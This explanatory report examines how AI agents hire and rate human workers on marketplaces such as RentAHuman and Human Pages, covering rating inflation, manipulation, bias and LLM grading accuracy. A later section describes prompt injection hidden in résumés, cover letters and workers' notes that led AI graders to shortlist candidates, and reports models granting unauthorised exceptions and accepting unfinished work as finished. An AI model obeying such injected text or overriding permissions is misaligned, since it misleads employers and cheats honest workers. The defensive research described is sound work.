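# Reputation systems for AI agents that rate and hire human workers: manipulation, bias and exclusion

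## How AI agents hire people and what a reputation system records

A reputation system is the set of rules by which an online platform collects judgements of past work, combines them and shows them to the next buyer. A familiar example is the star rating that customers leave after a taxi ride. Freelance marketplaces adopted such systems early because their buyers and workers usually never meet. The rater (whoever gives the rating after a job) has nearly always been human.

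That began to change in February 2026, when RentAHuman opened a marketplace where software can hire people. The site took a day and a half to write with AI help, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Several similar sites now operate. Their customers are AI agents, programs that use a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. A language model is a system that learned from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Agents act through programming interfaces, sets of commands that one program accepts from another, so they can search a site or post a job without a screen or mouse. An AI buyer is an agent that chooses, instructs, pays or rates a human worker on behalf of a person or firm. The person or firm matters because, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), no legal system recognises the agent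 as a person, and legislators wrote no contract or labour law with such a party in mind.

### One hire from start to finish

RentAPerson, one of these sites, supplies agents with a "skill", a text file of instructions that the agent loads and follows. The file's entry in ClawHub, a public library of skills, is titled *Rent a Person*. Its example is a parcel delivery in San Francisco that takes about two hours, pays a fixed $45 and is due by 5 p.m.

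The agent registers with a name and an email address and receives a secret key, which it attaches to every later command. It then searches for people with the skill "delivery" who charge no more than $50 an hour. For each match, RentAPerson returns the person's name, short biography, skills, hourly rate, availability and location, along with a rating and a review count from its reputation system. The agent posts the task with its requirements (a vehicle, a photograph on delivery) and waits for people to apply.

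Each application reaches the agent as an automatic message with the applicant's name, their proposed price and the first 300 characters of their cover letter. The message doesn't include the applicant's rating. The agent can fetch it with a separate command, but RentAPerson's instructions don't require it to. They tell the agent to grade its confidence in the applicant as high, medium or low, based on experience, professionalism, price against budget, and availability. The agent is supposed to accept high-confidence applicants immediately and ask the others for more detail. Another passage in the instructions contradicts this by telling the agent to question applicants by default before accepting or rejecting them.

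In an earlier copy of the same instructions, *OpenClaw Agent Skill*, the agent next creates a booking, a record that ties one person to one task. The courier makes the delivery and uploads photographs and notes as proof. The agent receives the number of photographs and the first 200 characters of the notes, and can retrieve the rest. RentAPerson asks the agent to reply within 30 seconds. If the agent is satisfied with the evidence, it marks the task complete.

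Most of these marketplaces use escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money from the start of a job and pays it out once the buyer approves the result. RentAPerson's file contains only a command for updating a booking's payment, but RentAHuman explains escrow in more detail in the guide to its agent software, which Pkg Stats' *RentAHuman MCP Server* reproduces. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools.) In the guide's example, a buyer orders product photographs for $200 with a deadline of 1 April, and the escrow pays the photographer on 3 April unless the buyer acts before then. An unhappy buyer can open a dispute, which freezes the money until RentAHuman's staff decide. A payment on RentAHuman can therefore mean either that the buyer approved the work or only that the buyer didn't object in time.

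Last, the agent leaves a review. It sends RentAPerson identifiers for the worker, the booking and itself, along with a numerical rating and a comment. The sample review that agents see has five stars and the comment "Completed the delivery perfectly and on time." RentAPerson allows reviews only for bookings, so if an agent hires a courier by accepting an application and skips the extra booking step, even a perfect delivery would add nothing to the courier's record.

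Human oversight varies from site to site. RentAPerson wants the agent to process messages and applications without waiting for its user. Human Pages, a rival marketplace, instructs agents to confirm the price and task with the user before every offer, and to confirm again before approving the work, according to the command descriptions listed in Glama's *Human Pages*. Sazabi's *RentAHuman*, a guide for connecting that company's own agent to RentAHuman, advises customers to leave a read-only switch on unless they intend the agent to act, because the agent's key "can hire workers and trigger payments". Later buyers who see a rating have no way to tell how much human oversight was involved.

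### Why a buyer wants a record

A buyer hiring remotely cannot see a worker's skill before the hire, such as whether a courier knows the city or a photographer can light a room. After the hire, the buyer cannot see how carefully the worker does the job, only the proof the worker sends back. That proof can be misleading, as when a courier photographs a parcel on the wrong doorstep.

A record of past jobs helps a buyer judge a worker's skill from other people's experience. Suppose half of a site's couriers are reliable and deliver properly nine times in ten, the other half do so five times in ten, and buyers report every delivery honestly. With no record, the chance that a given courier is one of the reliable ones is 50%. One good report raises it to 64% (0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.5). Five good reports and no bad ones raise it to 95%.

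A reputation record gives workers an incentive to make an effort. A courier who works carelessly saves time but loses some future jobs if later buyers read about it, so careful work is worthwhile whenever the expected loss is larger than the saving. The incentive depends on the courier expecting to look for more work on the same site and expecting buyers to consider ratings when they choose. On a site with few jobs, or one whose agents pick applicants by their cover letters, the incentive is weak however accurate the ratings are.

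Workers in an online labour market face uncertainty about employers, just as employers do about workers. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2019) describes an experiment, with human employers, on whether reputation can keep employers honest. At least one AI marketplace, Human Pages, gives each registered agent a public profile with reputation statistics, according to *Human Pages*, the site's entry in a second directory.

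### What the marketplaces store

Operators of these sites publish the commands an agent can use, which show fairly exactly what an AI buyer can read and write about a worker. The table covers the three sites above and two smaller ones: Pay Humans, which sells expert work and whose commands appear in *Pay Humans*, and RentHuman, a Russian service in Glama's directory.

| Marketplace | What an agent can read about a worker | How an agent can record its verdict |
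|---|---|---|
| RentAPerson | Rating, number of reviews, the reviews, verification | A number and a comment, for bookings |
| Human Pages | Rating, completed jobs, identity-verification score | A rating from 1 to 5 and an optional comment, for completed jobs |
| RentAHuman | Reviews and ratings, verification | Approve and pay, or open a dispute; no command for rating |
| Pay Humans | Profile with a rating | Accept the work, which pays the worker; no command for rating |
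| RentHuman | Applications and submitted files | Approve, ask for a revision or reject; no command for rating |

RentAHuman is the largest of these platforms, and its rating system is the least clear. Its homepage, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026. It sets out four steps (prompt, match, proof, payment), and at the matching step it tells buyers to check "profile verification" or let their AI agent make the match. The homepage does not mention ratings, but the site has them. Apify's *$0.9/1k Rentahuman Job Scraper* describes a commercial tool that copies the site's public listings, returns a rating, a review count and a verification flag for each one, and can sort them by "top rated". RentAHuman's agent software can fetch a named person's reviews and ratings but has no command for writing a review, so it is unclear who writes them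 and whether AI buyers contribute at all.

Agents may find few ratings or reviews to read. The sample result on Apify's page, dated 27 May 2026, is the first of 108 listings in a "top rated" search for photography, and it has a rating of 0 and no reviews. If the search sorts by rating, none of the other 107 had a rating either. This is one search on one day through a third party's tool, but it is consistent with a site where most people have yet to get any work.

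Recording a new worker's rating as 0 is a small design flaw. A person who reads "0 stars, 0 reviews" understands that the worker is new. A language model has to infer this from the review count, and a simple program that filters on a minimum rating will exclude the worker. OpenTrain, a freelance marketplace specialising in data labelling, avoids the problem by returning an empty value for anyone without ratings. This flaw is easy to fix, though newcomers' difficulties go well beyond it.

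Human Pages ties reviews to finished jobs. The worker submits the work, the agent approves it, the job moves to "completed", and the agent can then leave a review. This makes fake reviews harder, since each one needs a job behind it. But work that the agent refuses to approve never reaches "completed" by this route, so the worst jobs may leave no rating at all. The remaining ratings would then make the work look better than it was, even if every rater were honest.

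The data a site stores also limits how agents can filter workers. According to *Human Pages*, the site's search command lets an agent sort people by rating or by number of completed jobs, which the operator calls "proven workers first". The agent can hide everyone below a minimum number of completed jobs, which excludes people on their first day.

### The February 2026 measurement of RentAHuman

The best evidence about what happens on such a site comes from RentAHuman's first weeks. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded every listing that the site's public interface returned on 20 February 2026. They found 303 tasks with a total of 12,049 places for workers. One listing can offer hundreds of places, for instance for 500 people to follow a social media account at a dollar each. The median price was $25 per worker.

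RentAHuman's server gives each poster an identifier that depends on how they connected. Mehta and Deshkumar used it to sort the listings, and found that 204 came through the ordinary website, 52 through the programming interface and 47 through the MCP connection for AI agents. The last two channels are programmatic, and together they account for 99 listings, or 32.7%. A person can write a script that posts jobs, so these listings did not necessarily come from autonomous agents, but their timing supports a good deal of automation. Among programmatic posts, 41.8% followed the previous one within a minute, against 16.7% on the website. One account posted 20 listings under three different display names, with a median gap of 28 seconds. The 99 could also undercount listings by agents, since an agent that operates a web browser looks like a person.

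Workers could see almost none of this. Each listing has a field for the type of poster, and it read "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 programmatic ones. The same gap would hamper a reputation system. Without a reliable record of which buyers are machines, the platform cannot check whether machines rate workers differently than people do, or correct for any difference.

Mehta and Deshkumar report 50,953 applications in the text of their paper, with a median of 29 per listing and a maximum of 7,815. But their breakdown by channel adds up to 29,953, which is probably the right total because it matches the conversion rate they calculate from page views. Their figures for filled places also conflict, but all of them put the share filled below 3%.

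The most important finding for reputation is that 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" showed zero workers hired. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that posters collected work from applicants and then closed the listings without hiring or paying anyone. One of the two authors applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as the listing asked, sent a screenshot and never heard back. This single trial isn't enough to support their conclusion that the practice is widespread, since posters may also have given up on a task, found someone elsewhere or been testing the site. The 35 listings do show that posters could mark a listing "completed" without hiring anyone, so the label would have been almost worthless to a reputation system as evidence of work done.

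Mehta and Deshkumar's data cover 14 days, and 57.1% of the listings date from launch week, when automated accounts were unusually active. The programmatic share then fell to 24.3%. The data exclude private messages and listings that posters or moderators had already hidden or deleted, so a hire arranged through private messages would not show. The study also did not collect ratings, so it does not show how AI buyers rate workers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, calls for replication on other platforms and at other times before anyone generalises from these figures. It lists reputation manipulation and discriminatory allocation of tasks among the questions still to study.

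Later reporting suggests that the number of workers on the site grew much faster than the amount of work. RentAHuman claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of launch, about 45 for every place on offer in the February data. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that WIRED reporter Reece Rogers listed himself at $5 an hour and no agent contacted him. He applied for a $10 job and got no answer. When he hesitated over a $110 flower delivery, the agent offering it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He made no money in two days. In October, Pérez Colomé (2026) still judged the platform's success "symbolic for now" in *Hire a human*.

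### Agents on older platforms and agents as managers

There is less evidence that AI agents hire through established freelance sites. Pkg Stats' *MCP-Human* describes a tool that lets an AI assistant post questions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a long-running marketplace for small online tasks. Its developer presents it mainly as a proof of concept, and the published copy shows seven downloads. OpenTrain's programming interface would give an agent a far more detailed record of a worker than any of the new sites: total earnings, hours billed, a job success score, an average rating and the text of employers' reviews. Such an interface makes it easy for agents to hire people, but it is not evidence that they do.

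Agents also manage people in a few experiments. *RentAHuman*, the company's launch text on Y Combinator, reports live deployments that include data collection for AI and robotics firms and a laundromat under AI management, but gives no results. An agent managing a laundromat could learn how skilled its staff are by judging their work week after week, while an agent that needs a courier for two hours has to depend on strangers' ratings.

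### How a record goes wrong

Ratings mislead buyers in three main ways. One is reputation inflation, in which ratings rise because raters lower their standards while the work stays the same. If raters in the courier example give half of all failed deliveries a good report, out of kindness or haste, a courier with five good reports in a row has a 77% chance of being reliable, compared with 95% if all reports are honest. The inflated reports make bad couriers harder to tell apart from good ones. On the AI marketplaces, the sample review could add to inflation, since a model that sticks closely to the example in its instructions may start from five stars.

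Manipulation means deliberately faking ratings, buying them or extracting them by threats. RentAHuman's agent software allows one installation to create several identities and switch between them, and an agent can register with just a name and an email address. This would make it easy for an operator to pose as many independent buyers. The marketplaces also list tasks that could help with manipulation. Mehta and Deshkumar found eight listings for workers to open accounts on other services, some for up to 100 accounts, and five for buying followers or comments on social media.

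Bias enters when a rating reflects something other than the worker's performance, such as the rater's prejudice about a name or a face, or conditions the worker doesn't control. *Reputation Agent* (Toxtli, Richmond-Fuller and Savage, 2020) describes how customers on gig platforms mark workers down for such conditions, which can lose workers jobs or get them removed from the site. It presents a tool that uses machine learning to detect these factors in a review while the customer is writing it. The tool was designed for human customers. An AI buyer that rates a courier from three photographs and a line of notes may have less to be prejudiced about, but it is also less likely to find out about problems outside the courier's control, such as a broken lift.

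## When an AI model judges the work

An AI buyer rates a worker in four steps. It works from instructions, collects the proof the worker sends, uses a language model to compare the two, and turns the result into stars and a comment. Each step can introduce an error, and later buyers see only the stars and the comment.

Mehta and Deshkumar collected no ratings in their study of RentAHuman, so the closest evidence comes from language models that grade essays, exams, job applications and conversations. This evidence applies unevenly to errands, because a model can read an entire essay before grading it but rates a delivery from a photograph and a few lines of notes.

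### The instructions

Instructions can fail because people cannot state everything they want or because the agent misreads what they did state. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents in markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect better models to misread less, though people may still leave some wishes unstated. A user who wants a parcel delivered by 5 p.m. may never have considered whether the courier can leave it with a neighbour. The agent has to decide this when it rates the job, and a wrong guess can hurt the courier's record.

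The marketplaces give agents little guidance on rating work. Glama's listing for *leave_review*, the rating command on Human Pages, does not define what three stars means. A rubric, a written list of what good work contains and how much each part is worth, would provide that guidance. In the exam-grading experiment in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small, cheap models with a rubric gave the same scores as the most expensive ones. Without the rubric, scores rose and differed more between models.

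Rubrics did not help AI models mark open-ended work in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Adding a university's full rubric increased the average error of Google's Gemini 3 Flash by 1.26 marks out of 100 and made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. These results probably differ from the exam results because the exam rubrics contained an official answer, which accounted for nearly all of their benefit. A delivery also has a clear right answer, since the parcel either reached the address by 5 p.m. or didn't, so a short checklist would probably make AI buyers' ratings of deliveries more consistent.

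A single sentence in the instructions can also ruin a model's grading. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used a computer vision exam that 570 students took and two people marked independently. With a neutral prompt, the best model's totals differed from the average of the two human marks by 1.64 points out of 35, while the two humans differed from each other by 2.61. This comparison slightly favours the model because averaging two marks reduces noise, but the model also did better than a single human grader in a test that allowed for this.

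The researchers then added three sentences that told the models to grade harshly. Of 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 14 differed from the human marks by an average of 8 points or more, and three gave almost every student zero. Replacing "harsh" with "fair" and keeping the other two sentences changed little, so the harsh tone was not the cause. One of those two sentences, "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly", was enough by itself to make two of three models stop grading. Commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic became more severe but kept grading. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points.

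On a second exam with 1,038 students, the same three sentences made ten of the 17 open models worse. The other seven improved because they had been too generous before. An employer who tells an agent not to pay for incomplete work gives it an instruction close to the harmful sentence. If a courier then delivers two parcels out of three, the rating may depend on which model the employer uses, and the courier doesn't know the model or the instruction. Habibullah and colleagues found that further training fixed the problem. After five small models had trained on about 3,900 examples with human marks, the harsh prompts changed their average error by at most 0.32 points. A marketplace could do the same only if people first carefully rated a few thousand of its jobs.

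### The evidence and the observation problem

An agent that pays for physical work sees only the proof that the worker sends back. A better model does not remove this observation problem, because the missing information never reaches the model.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) recorded what 779 listings from 31 May 2026, all but one of them on RentAHuman, asked workers to send. The most common request was a written statement (57.8%), followed by a photograph (37.1%). Only 83 listings asked for evidence of the worker's location, so at most 22% of the 378 listings that involved action in the physical world did.

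The 72 listings that the platforms labelled as coming from an agent or bot asked for photographs more often than those labelled as human (56.9% against 35.1%) and for location less often (2.8% against 11.7%). These listings came from only 20 display names, and YeckehZaare does not consider any individual difference confirmed. If the pattern holds, AI buyers rely more than people do on photographs, the kind of proof that is easiest to stage.

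Suppose one courier delivers correctly nine times in ten but takes a clear photograph only seven times in ten. Another delivers correctly five times in ten but always sends a clear photograph of a parcel on a doorstep, even when the delivery is wrong. An agent that gives a good rating for every clear photograph will record seven good jobs out of ten for the first courier and ten out of ten for the second. The worse courier gets the higher rating, and more jobs will only make that ranking look more certain.

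If the agent rates the work from RentAPerson's automatic message without fetching the full proof, it sees only the number of photographs and the beginning of the worker's notes.

The same problem can make an agent blame the worker for someone else's mistake. If the agent supplied the wrong address or the shop had closed early, the courier's proof shows a parcel that nobody received. The agent could check its own messages to find out who caused the failure, if the program leaving the review still has them. Human customers also blame workers unfairly, as Toxtli and colleagues describe, but an AI buyer may also have made the error itself.

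*RealityBench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell if a photograph is adequate proof of work, using eleven computer-generated scenes of rooftop solar installation and vehicle repair. It is the closest published test to the situation of an AI buyer, but both trades have visible technical standards, and a delivery photograph has fewer features to check.

*OSReward* (2026) tests models that judge whether a task on a computer is complete. Most are too lenient. Two-thirds of all their errors are accepting an unfinished task as finished, and the share is at least 48% for every model tested. If AI buyers have the same tendency, workers who stop halfway will often receive full marks. Explicitly instructing the model to check each part of the task might help, but the paper leaves that for later work.

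Proof can also be faked. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of how well people and models recognise AI-made legal evidence, cites reports that shoppers allegedly sent AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds. The platforms said they could not tell whether AI had made the pictures. A courier could alter pictures in the same way.

Asking workers for more proof would narrow the gap but burden them further. YeckehZaare found that 30.9% of listings already ask for evidence of the worker's identity and 19.4% ask for repeated checks. Evidence from someone other than the worker, such as a code that the recipient reads out at the door, would give the agent more information while revealing less about the courier.

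### How models grade work they can read in full

About half of the listings in YeckehZaare's sample involve no physical action. When the work is a written report or a translation, the agent can read all of it, so studies of essay marking apply more directly.

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays by American school pupils on a scale of 1 to 6. They measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more heavily. The best open model reached 0.604. Agreement between two humans was 0.745, and the usual minimum for using automated scoring in practice is 0.70. Newer commercial models did better on a sample of 50 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, but with so few essays its true figure could plausibly be anywhere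 from 0.59 to 0.85.

Some of the 18 models scored too harshly and others too generously, with average errors ranging from 0.49 points too low to 0.28 too high. Two models from the same company, DeepSeek, differed by 0.32 points. But all the models' scores clustered in the middle. Of their scores, 97% were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. Essays that people gave a 6 received an average of 4.00 from the models, and essays that people gave a 1 received 2.15.

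Corsi and colleagues found the same crowding at universities. A difference of 10 marks between two assignments in the human marking shrank to 2.5 to 3 marks in the models' marking. The errors grew towards both ends of the scale:

| Mark from human examiners (out of 100) | Average error of the models |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 11.6 too high |
| 50–59 | 2.9 too high |
| 60–64 | 1.7 too low |
| 65–69 | 3.9 too low |
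| 70 and above | 11.9 too low |

Telling the models about this tendency and asking them to counter it did not improve any of the three, and it made Claude Opus 4.6 less accurate.

For workers, crowding in the middle means that the best lose part of their advantage and the worst gain some protection. Whether AI buyers' ratings would crowd around three, four or five stars is harder to predict. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), GPT-5-mini reviewed 1,441 computer science papers and inflated the ratings of the weaker ones, but stayed closer to human reviewers on the stronger ones. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that one judge model was biased toward a score of 4, and that the score attached to a reference answer substantially affects the scores that models give. This effect of reference scores makes RentAPerson's five-star sample review more worrying, because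 the review also pairs an example with a score.

Models compare better with people when the work is hard for people to judge too. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), human experts rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management. The experts agreed with each other moderately (a kappa of 0.45 to 0.64), and a model agreed with them about as well. Agreement between two people is the sensible standard for a model, and *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional deliverables, also uses it to check its automated grader. It would suit ratings of photography or design, where two clients often disagree. Ratings of deliveries need a stricter standard, because they can be factually wrong.

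Models are fairly consistent when they judge the same work again. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times at a setting that minimises randomness, and the degree class stayed the same for 86.7% to 99.4% of assignments, depending on the model. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports that when each evaluation of a cover letter was run four times, the scores typically spread by half a point or less on a ten-point scale. Agents on a marketplace may vary more, because each has its own user's wording and message history.

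Stable scores have a drawback for a reputation system, which depends on the errors of many raters cancelling out. Among 50 human customers, some will rate a worker too kindly and others too harshly, but 50 AI buyers may rely on only three or four models with similar biases. Corsi and colleagues found that all three of their models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with 18.8% if their errors had been independent. Averaging the three did not reliably beat the best single model. On a marketplace, the average of 50 such ratings would look precise but could still be wrong.

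Checking a sample of ratings against human judgement can remove part of the shared error. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to fit a formula that combined three models' scores with essay length. Agreement on the remaining essays rose to 0.758, slightly above the agreement between two humans. But the correction has to be made separately for each setting. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the best method reached a kappa of 0.616 at Cambridge and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan, so a correction that works for translations may fail for product photographs.

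### Length, polish and AI-written text

Rangel and Davalos mention earlier evidence that models comparing two answers side by side favour the longer one. But in their own study, human markers gave much higher scores to longer essays, and the models did so only weakly. Compared with the human markers, the models scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 too low. The exam judges in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* showed no length bias when they had a rubric. So a courier who writes long delivery notes may not get a better rating for them.

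The evidence that AI graders have a preference for certain styles is stronger. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as sentence complexity, range of vocabulary and word count. The human marks were reliably related to five of these features, and the models' combined marks to 20. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that AI graders will penalise people who express the same knowledge in less polished language. On a marketplace, those people would include many workers who write their proof notes in a second language.

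Workers can use AI to polish their work, and models tend to favor AI-written text, especially their own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested whether models preferred their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. The models chose their own versions over the human-written ones in 67% to 82% of comparisons, according to the summary by Pagan and colleagues, and candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist.

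Pagan and colleagues asked what happens when every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidate-job pairs, and nine of those models scored the letters. The evaluators largely preferred the same writing models, and all of them gave lower scores to letters from the two small models that can run free on a laptop. In the worst combination of models, about 8% of well-qualified candidates lost their place to weaker ones solely because of which models wrote the letters. The largest average advantage for any writing model fell from 0.45 to 0.12 when the evaluator could also see the candidate's CV.

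That drop is the most useful finding for errands. Style matters most when the model has little other evidence, so it should affect a rating based on a short note more than one based on a file the agent can test. It should matter even more when an agent chooses between cover letters from applicants it knows nothing about.

### The stars and the comment

The same score can reflect different judgments from different AI models. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four models score 210 artificial résumés from 0 to 100 and decide whether to shortlist or reject each one. The score that best separated a model's acceptances from its rejections was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 60 was therefore above the threshold for two of the models and below it for the other two. A site that converts such scores to stars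 and averages them across AI buyers without adjustment combines ratings made on different scales.

A yes-or-no judgment needs no scale but loses information. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the weaker version every time. Sites where an agent can only approve the work or open a dispute would record an excellent job and a barely acceptable one the same way. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales on six benchmarks and found that models and people agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5, which gives some support to star ratings over finer scales.

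The comment should let a later buyer check the star rating, but the two can contradict each other. In two of Habibullah and colleagues' runs with the harsh instructions, 20% and 43% of the answers that scored zero had written explanations that listed partial credit. A buyer who reads the comment would notice the contradiction, but an agent that filters workers by average rating would miss it, and the zero would still count toward the worker's average.

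### Instructions hidden in the work

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is judging as one stream of text, so text in the material that resembles an instruction can change what the model does. This is called prompt injection. An attacker can hide the text from human readers, for example by matching its colour to the page. On a marketplace, the injected text could be in a cover letter, a worker's notes or a submitted file.

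Some job applicants already hide text in their résumés for screening software to pick up. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés and found hidden text in about 1%. More than 90% of that text contained no commands, only extra skills or invented experience.

Commands are rarer but can work very well. Roy and colleagues placed instructions to shortlist the candidate inside résumés. Without defenses, three of the four models they tested frequently followed these instructions, with a success rate as high as about 96%. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, general instructions hidden in a paper failed to reshape GPT-5-mini's review, but hidden instructions aimed at particular parts of the review form could force extreme ratings and suppress criticism.

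The main defence is to mark outside text so that the model treats it as material to judge. Roy and colleagues tried a warning, a warning with boundary markers, and a warning with a special character in place of every space in the résumé. The best protection reduced the attacks' success rate to below 6%, but the effect depended on the model. A warning alone stopped every attack on GPT-OSS-120B, while Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed hidden instructions even with the special characters.

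*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compared such separation with filters that remove suspicious text. With the filters alone, 16.7% of attacks still worked, while separation alone stopped all of them. Both studies used fixed sets of attacks. An attacker who can try again after each failure, as a worker with many small jobs can, may succeed more often.

Separation does not protect against the more common kind of hidden text. If a file contains invented qualifications in invisible type, even a well-protected model will treat them as evidence. Zhang and colleagues' detectors, which the recruitment firm hireEZ now uses, look for text that a computer can extract from a file but a person could not see on the page. They may not help with a courier's notes, where a false statement that the customer signed for the parcel can be fully visible.

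When an attack succeeds, the model's written reasons become unreliable too. In all 93 cases where Roy and colleagues' attacks reversed a decision, the reasons contained a new error or contradiction, compared with 8 of 2,098 cases where the decision held. An employer who reviews the reasons might catch some of these problems, but not if the agent pays and rates workers unattended.

Roy and colleagues also tested how models responded to people inside the hiring firm who asked for exceptions they had no right to grant. Without any rules about permissions, the models complied 65% of the time. Explicit rules reduced this to 6%, and marking the request as outside text reduced it further to about 1%. A worker could try something similar by messaging an AI buyer while posing as the marketplace's support staff. Roy and colleagues advise that the surrounding software should verify who is asking and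 enforce the permissions itself, because a prompt can only describe them. Human Pages' rule that agents confirm with the user before approving work comes close to this for payments, but it is still an instruction to the model, which someone could try to override with hidden text.

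## Why public ratings rise until they say little

Human raters often publish a higher score than they think the work deserves, so average scores can climb for years until nearly every worker looks excellent. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) traced this process on a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. All the raters were human, so the study applies to AI buyers only by analogy.

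### How far the ratings rose

The platform had already removed the most obvious reason for dishonest ratings, which is fear of a bad rating in return. When a contract ended, employer and worker each had 14 days to review the other, and neither could read the other's review before writing their own. Employers scored six aspects of the job from 1 to 5. Skills and quality of work counted for 20% each, and availability, punctuality, communication and cooperation for 15% each. Larger contracts weighed more in a worker's average, and the worker's profile displayed the last six months most prominently. Over the platform's history, 81.8% of employers left a rating.

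The average rating still rose, from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, with nearly half of the increase in 2007. The share of contracts with a perfect five stars grew from 33% to 85%. Employers regularly gave three stars or fewer in the early years, but such ratings almost disappeared.

A changing mix of users or jobs doesn't explain the rise in ratings. Filippas and colleagues found much the same rise in the first contracts of both employers and workers, among experienced users, in jobs under $100 and over $1,000, and in the two most common kinds of task. Ratings also rose on four other marketplaces: a competing freelance site, a home-sharing platform, a site for short-term rentals of durable goods, and a platform for services in several American cities. The services platform assigns a provider to each customer, so customers getting better at choosing can't explain the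 rise there.

### Better work and lower standards

Higher ratings could still reflect better work. Search tools improve, weak workers leave and prices fall, all of which would make employers happier. Nobody has a record of how good each job was, so Filippas and colleagues looked for a second measure of employers' satisfaction that was under less pressure than the public stars. If the stars rise faster than the second measure, the difference suggests that employers have lowered their standards.

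The platform provided such a measure when it began asking employers privately, after each contract, whether they would hire the worker again for a similar project. It promised not to show the answers to workers or other employers. About 15% of employers answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less in the same period. Of those who privately answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more, and 15.7% gave more than 4.75. Employers almost never praised a worker privately and criticized them publicly.

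From June 2014, the private question used a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, employers' average private score fell while their average public rating for the same contracts rose slightly, and by the end the two had moved 3.5 percentage points apart. Employers were rating more generously in public even as they became less satisfied.

These scores cover less than a year, so Filippas and colleagues used written reviews to study the whole period. A critical comment hurts a worker less than a low star rating, because the platform doesn't average comments and buyers have to look for them. The researchers trained a program on 1,492 early reviews to predict an employer's star rating from the words alone, then ran it on all the later ones. In effect, it estimated how many stars an early employer would have given with the same wording. By early 2016 the predicted average had risen from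 3.96 to 4.25, and the actual average from 3.96 to 4.86. Changes in wording accounted for about a third of the actual increase, and the researchers attribute the other 67.7% to inflation.

Training on a larger set of 10,555 reviews from a later period gave 56.6%. A simpler method, without prediction, compares the ratings given with the same phrase in different years. Employers who called a job "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

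The exact share of the increase due to inflation is less certain than these figures suggest. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the work, put it at 35–45% or more. The abstract of the published article (2022) attributes "much of" the increase to inflation and gives no number. The researchers consider their estimates a minimum because written praise inflates too. One employer, for example, called a freelancer's work "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development".

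But the method can also overstate inflation. A few words often give a program too little information to predict stars accurately, so its predictions stay close to the average in its training data. If the work improved, the predictions would rise too little, and some of the improvement would be counted as inflation. The private scores don't depend on such a program, and they fell while public ratings rose. So employers clearly did lower their standards, though nobody can say whether this explains 40% or 70% of the rise.

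The rise made ratings less useful for distinguishing between workers. Filippas and colleagues measured how much of the variation in ratings each quarter came from differences between workers and how much was noise. The share from noise grew from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016. This calculation assumes that the spread of workers' abilities stayed the same. If abilities became more alike, that would explain part of the change.

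Platforms can't fully correct ratings for inflation the way economists correct prices, because the scale stops at five. Once excellent and adequate workers all have five stars, no formula can separate them by rating.

### The cost that falls back on the rater

Employers praise workers they wouldn't rehire because some of the harm from a bad rating comes back to the employer, which Filippas and colleagues call reflected cost. A worker who loses future jobs may complain, bad-mouth the employer or refuse to work with them again. Other workers may avoid an employer known for strict ratings. Some employers also feel guilty. The 2019 version of *Reputation Inflation* cites the platform's own surveys, in which some employers said they feared retaliation and others said they did not want to harm the worker. In a survey in the 2017 version, 20% said they had felt pressure to leave a more positive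 public rating.

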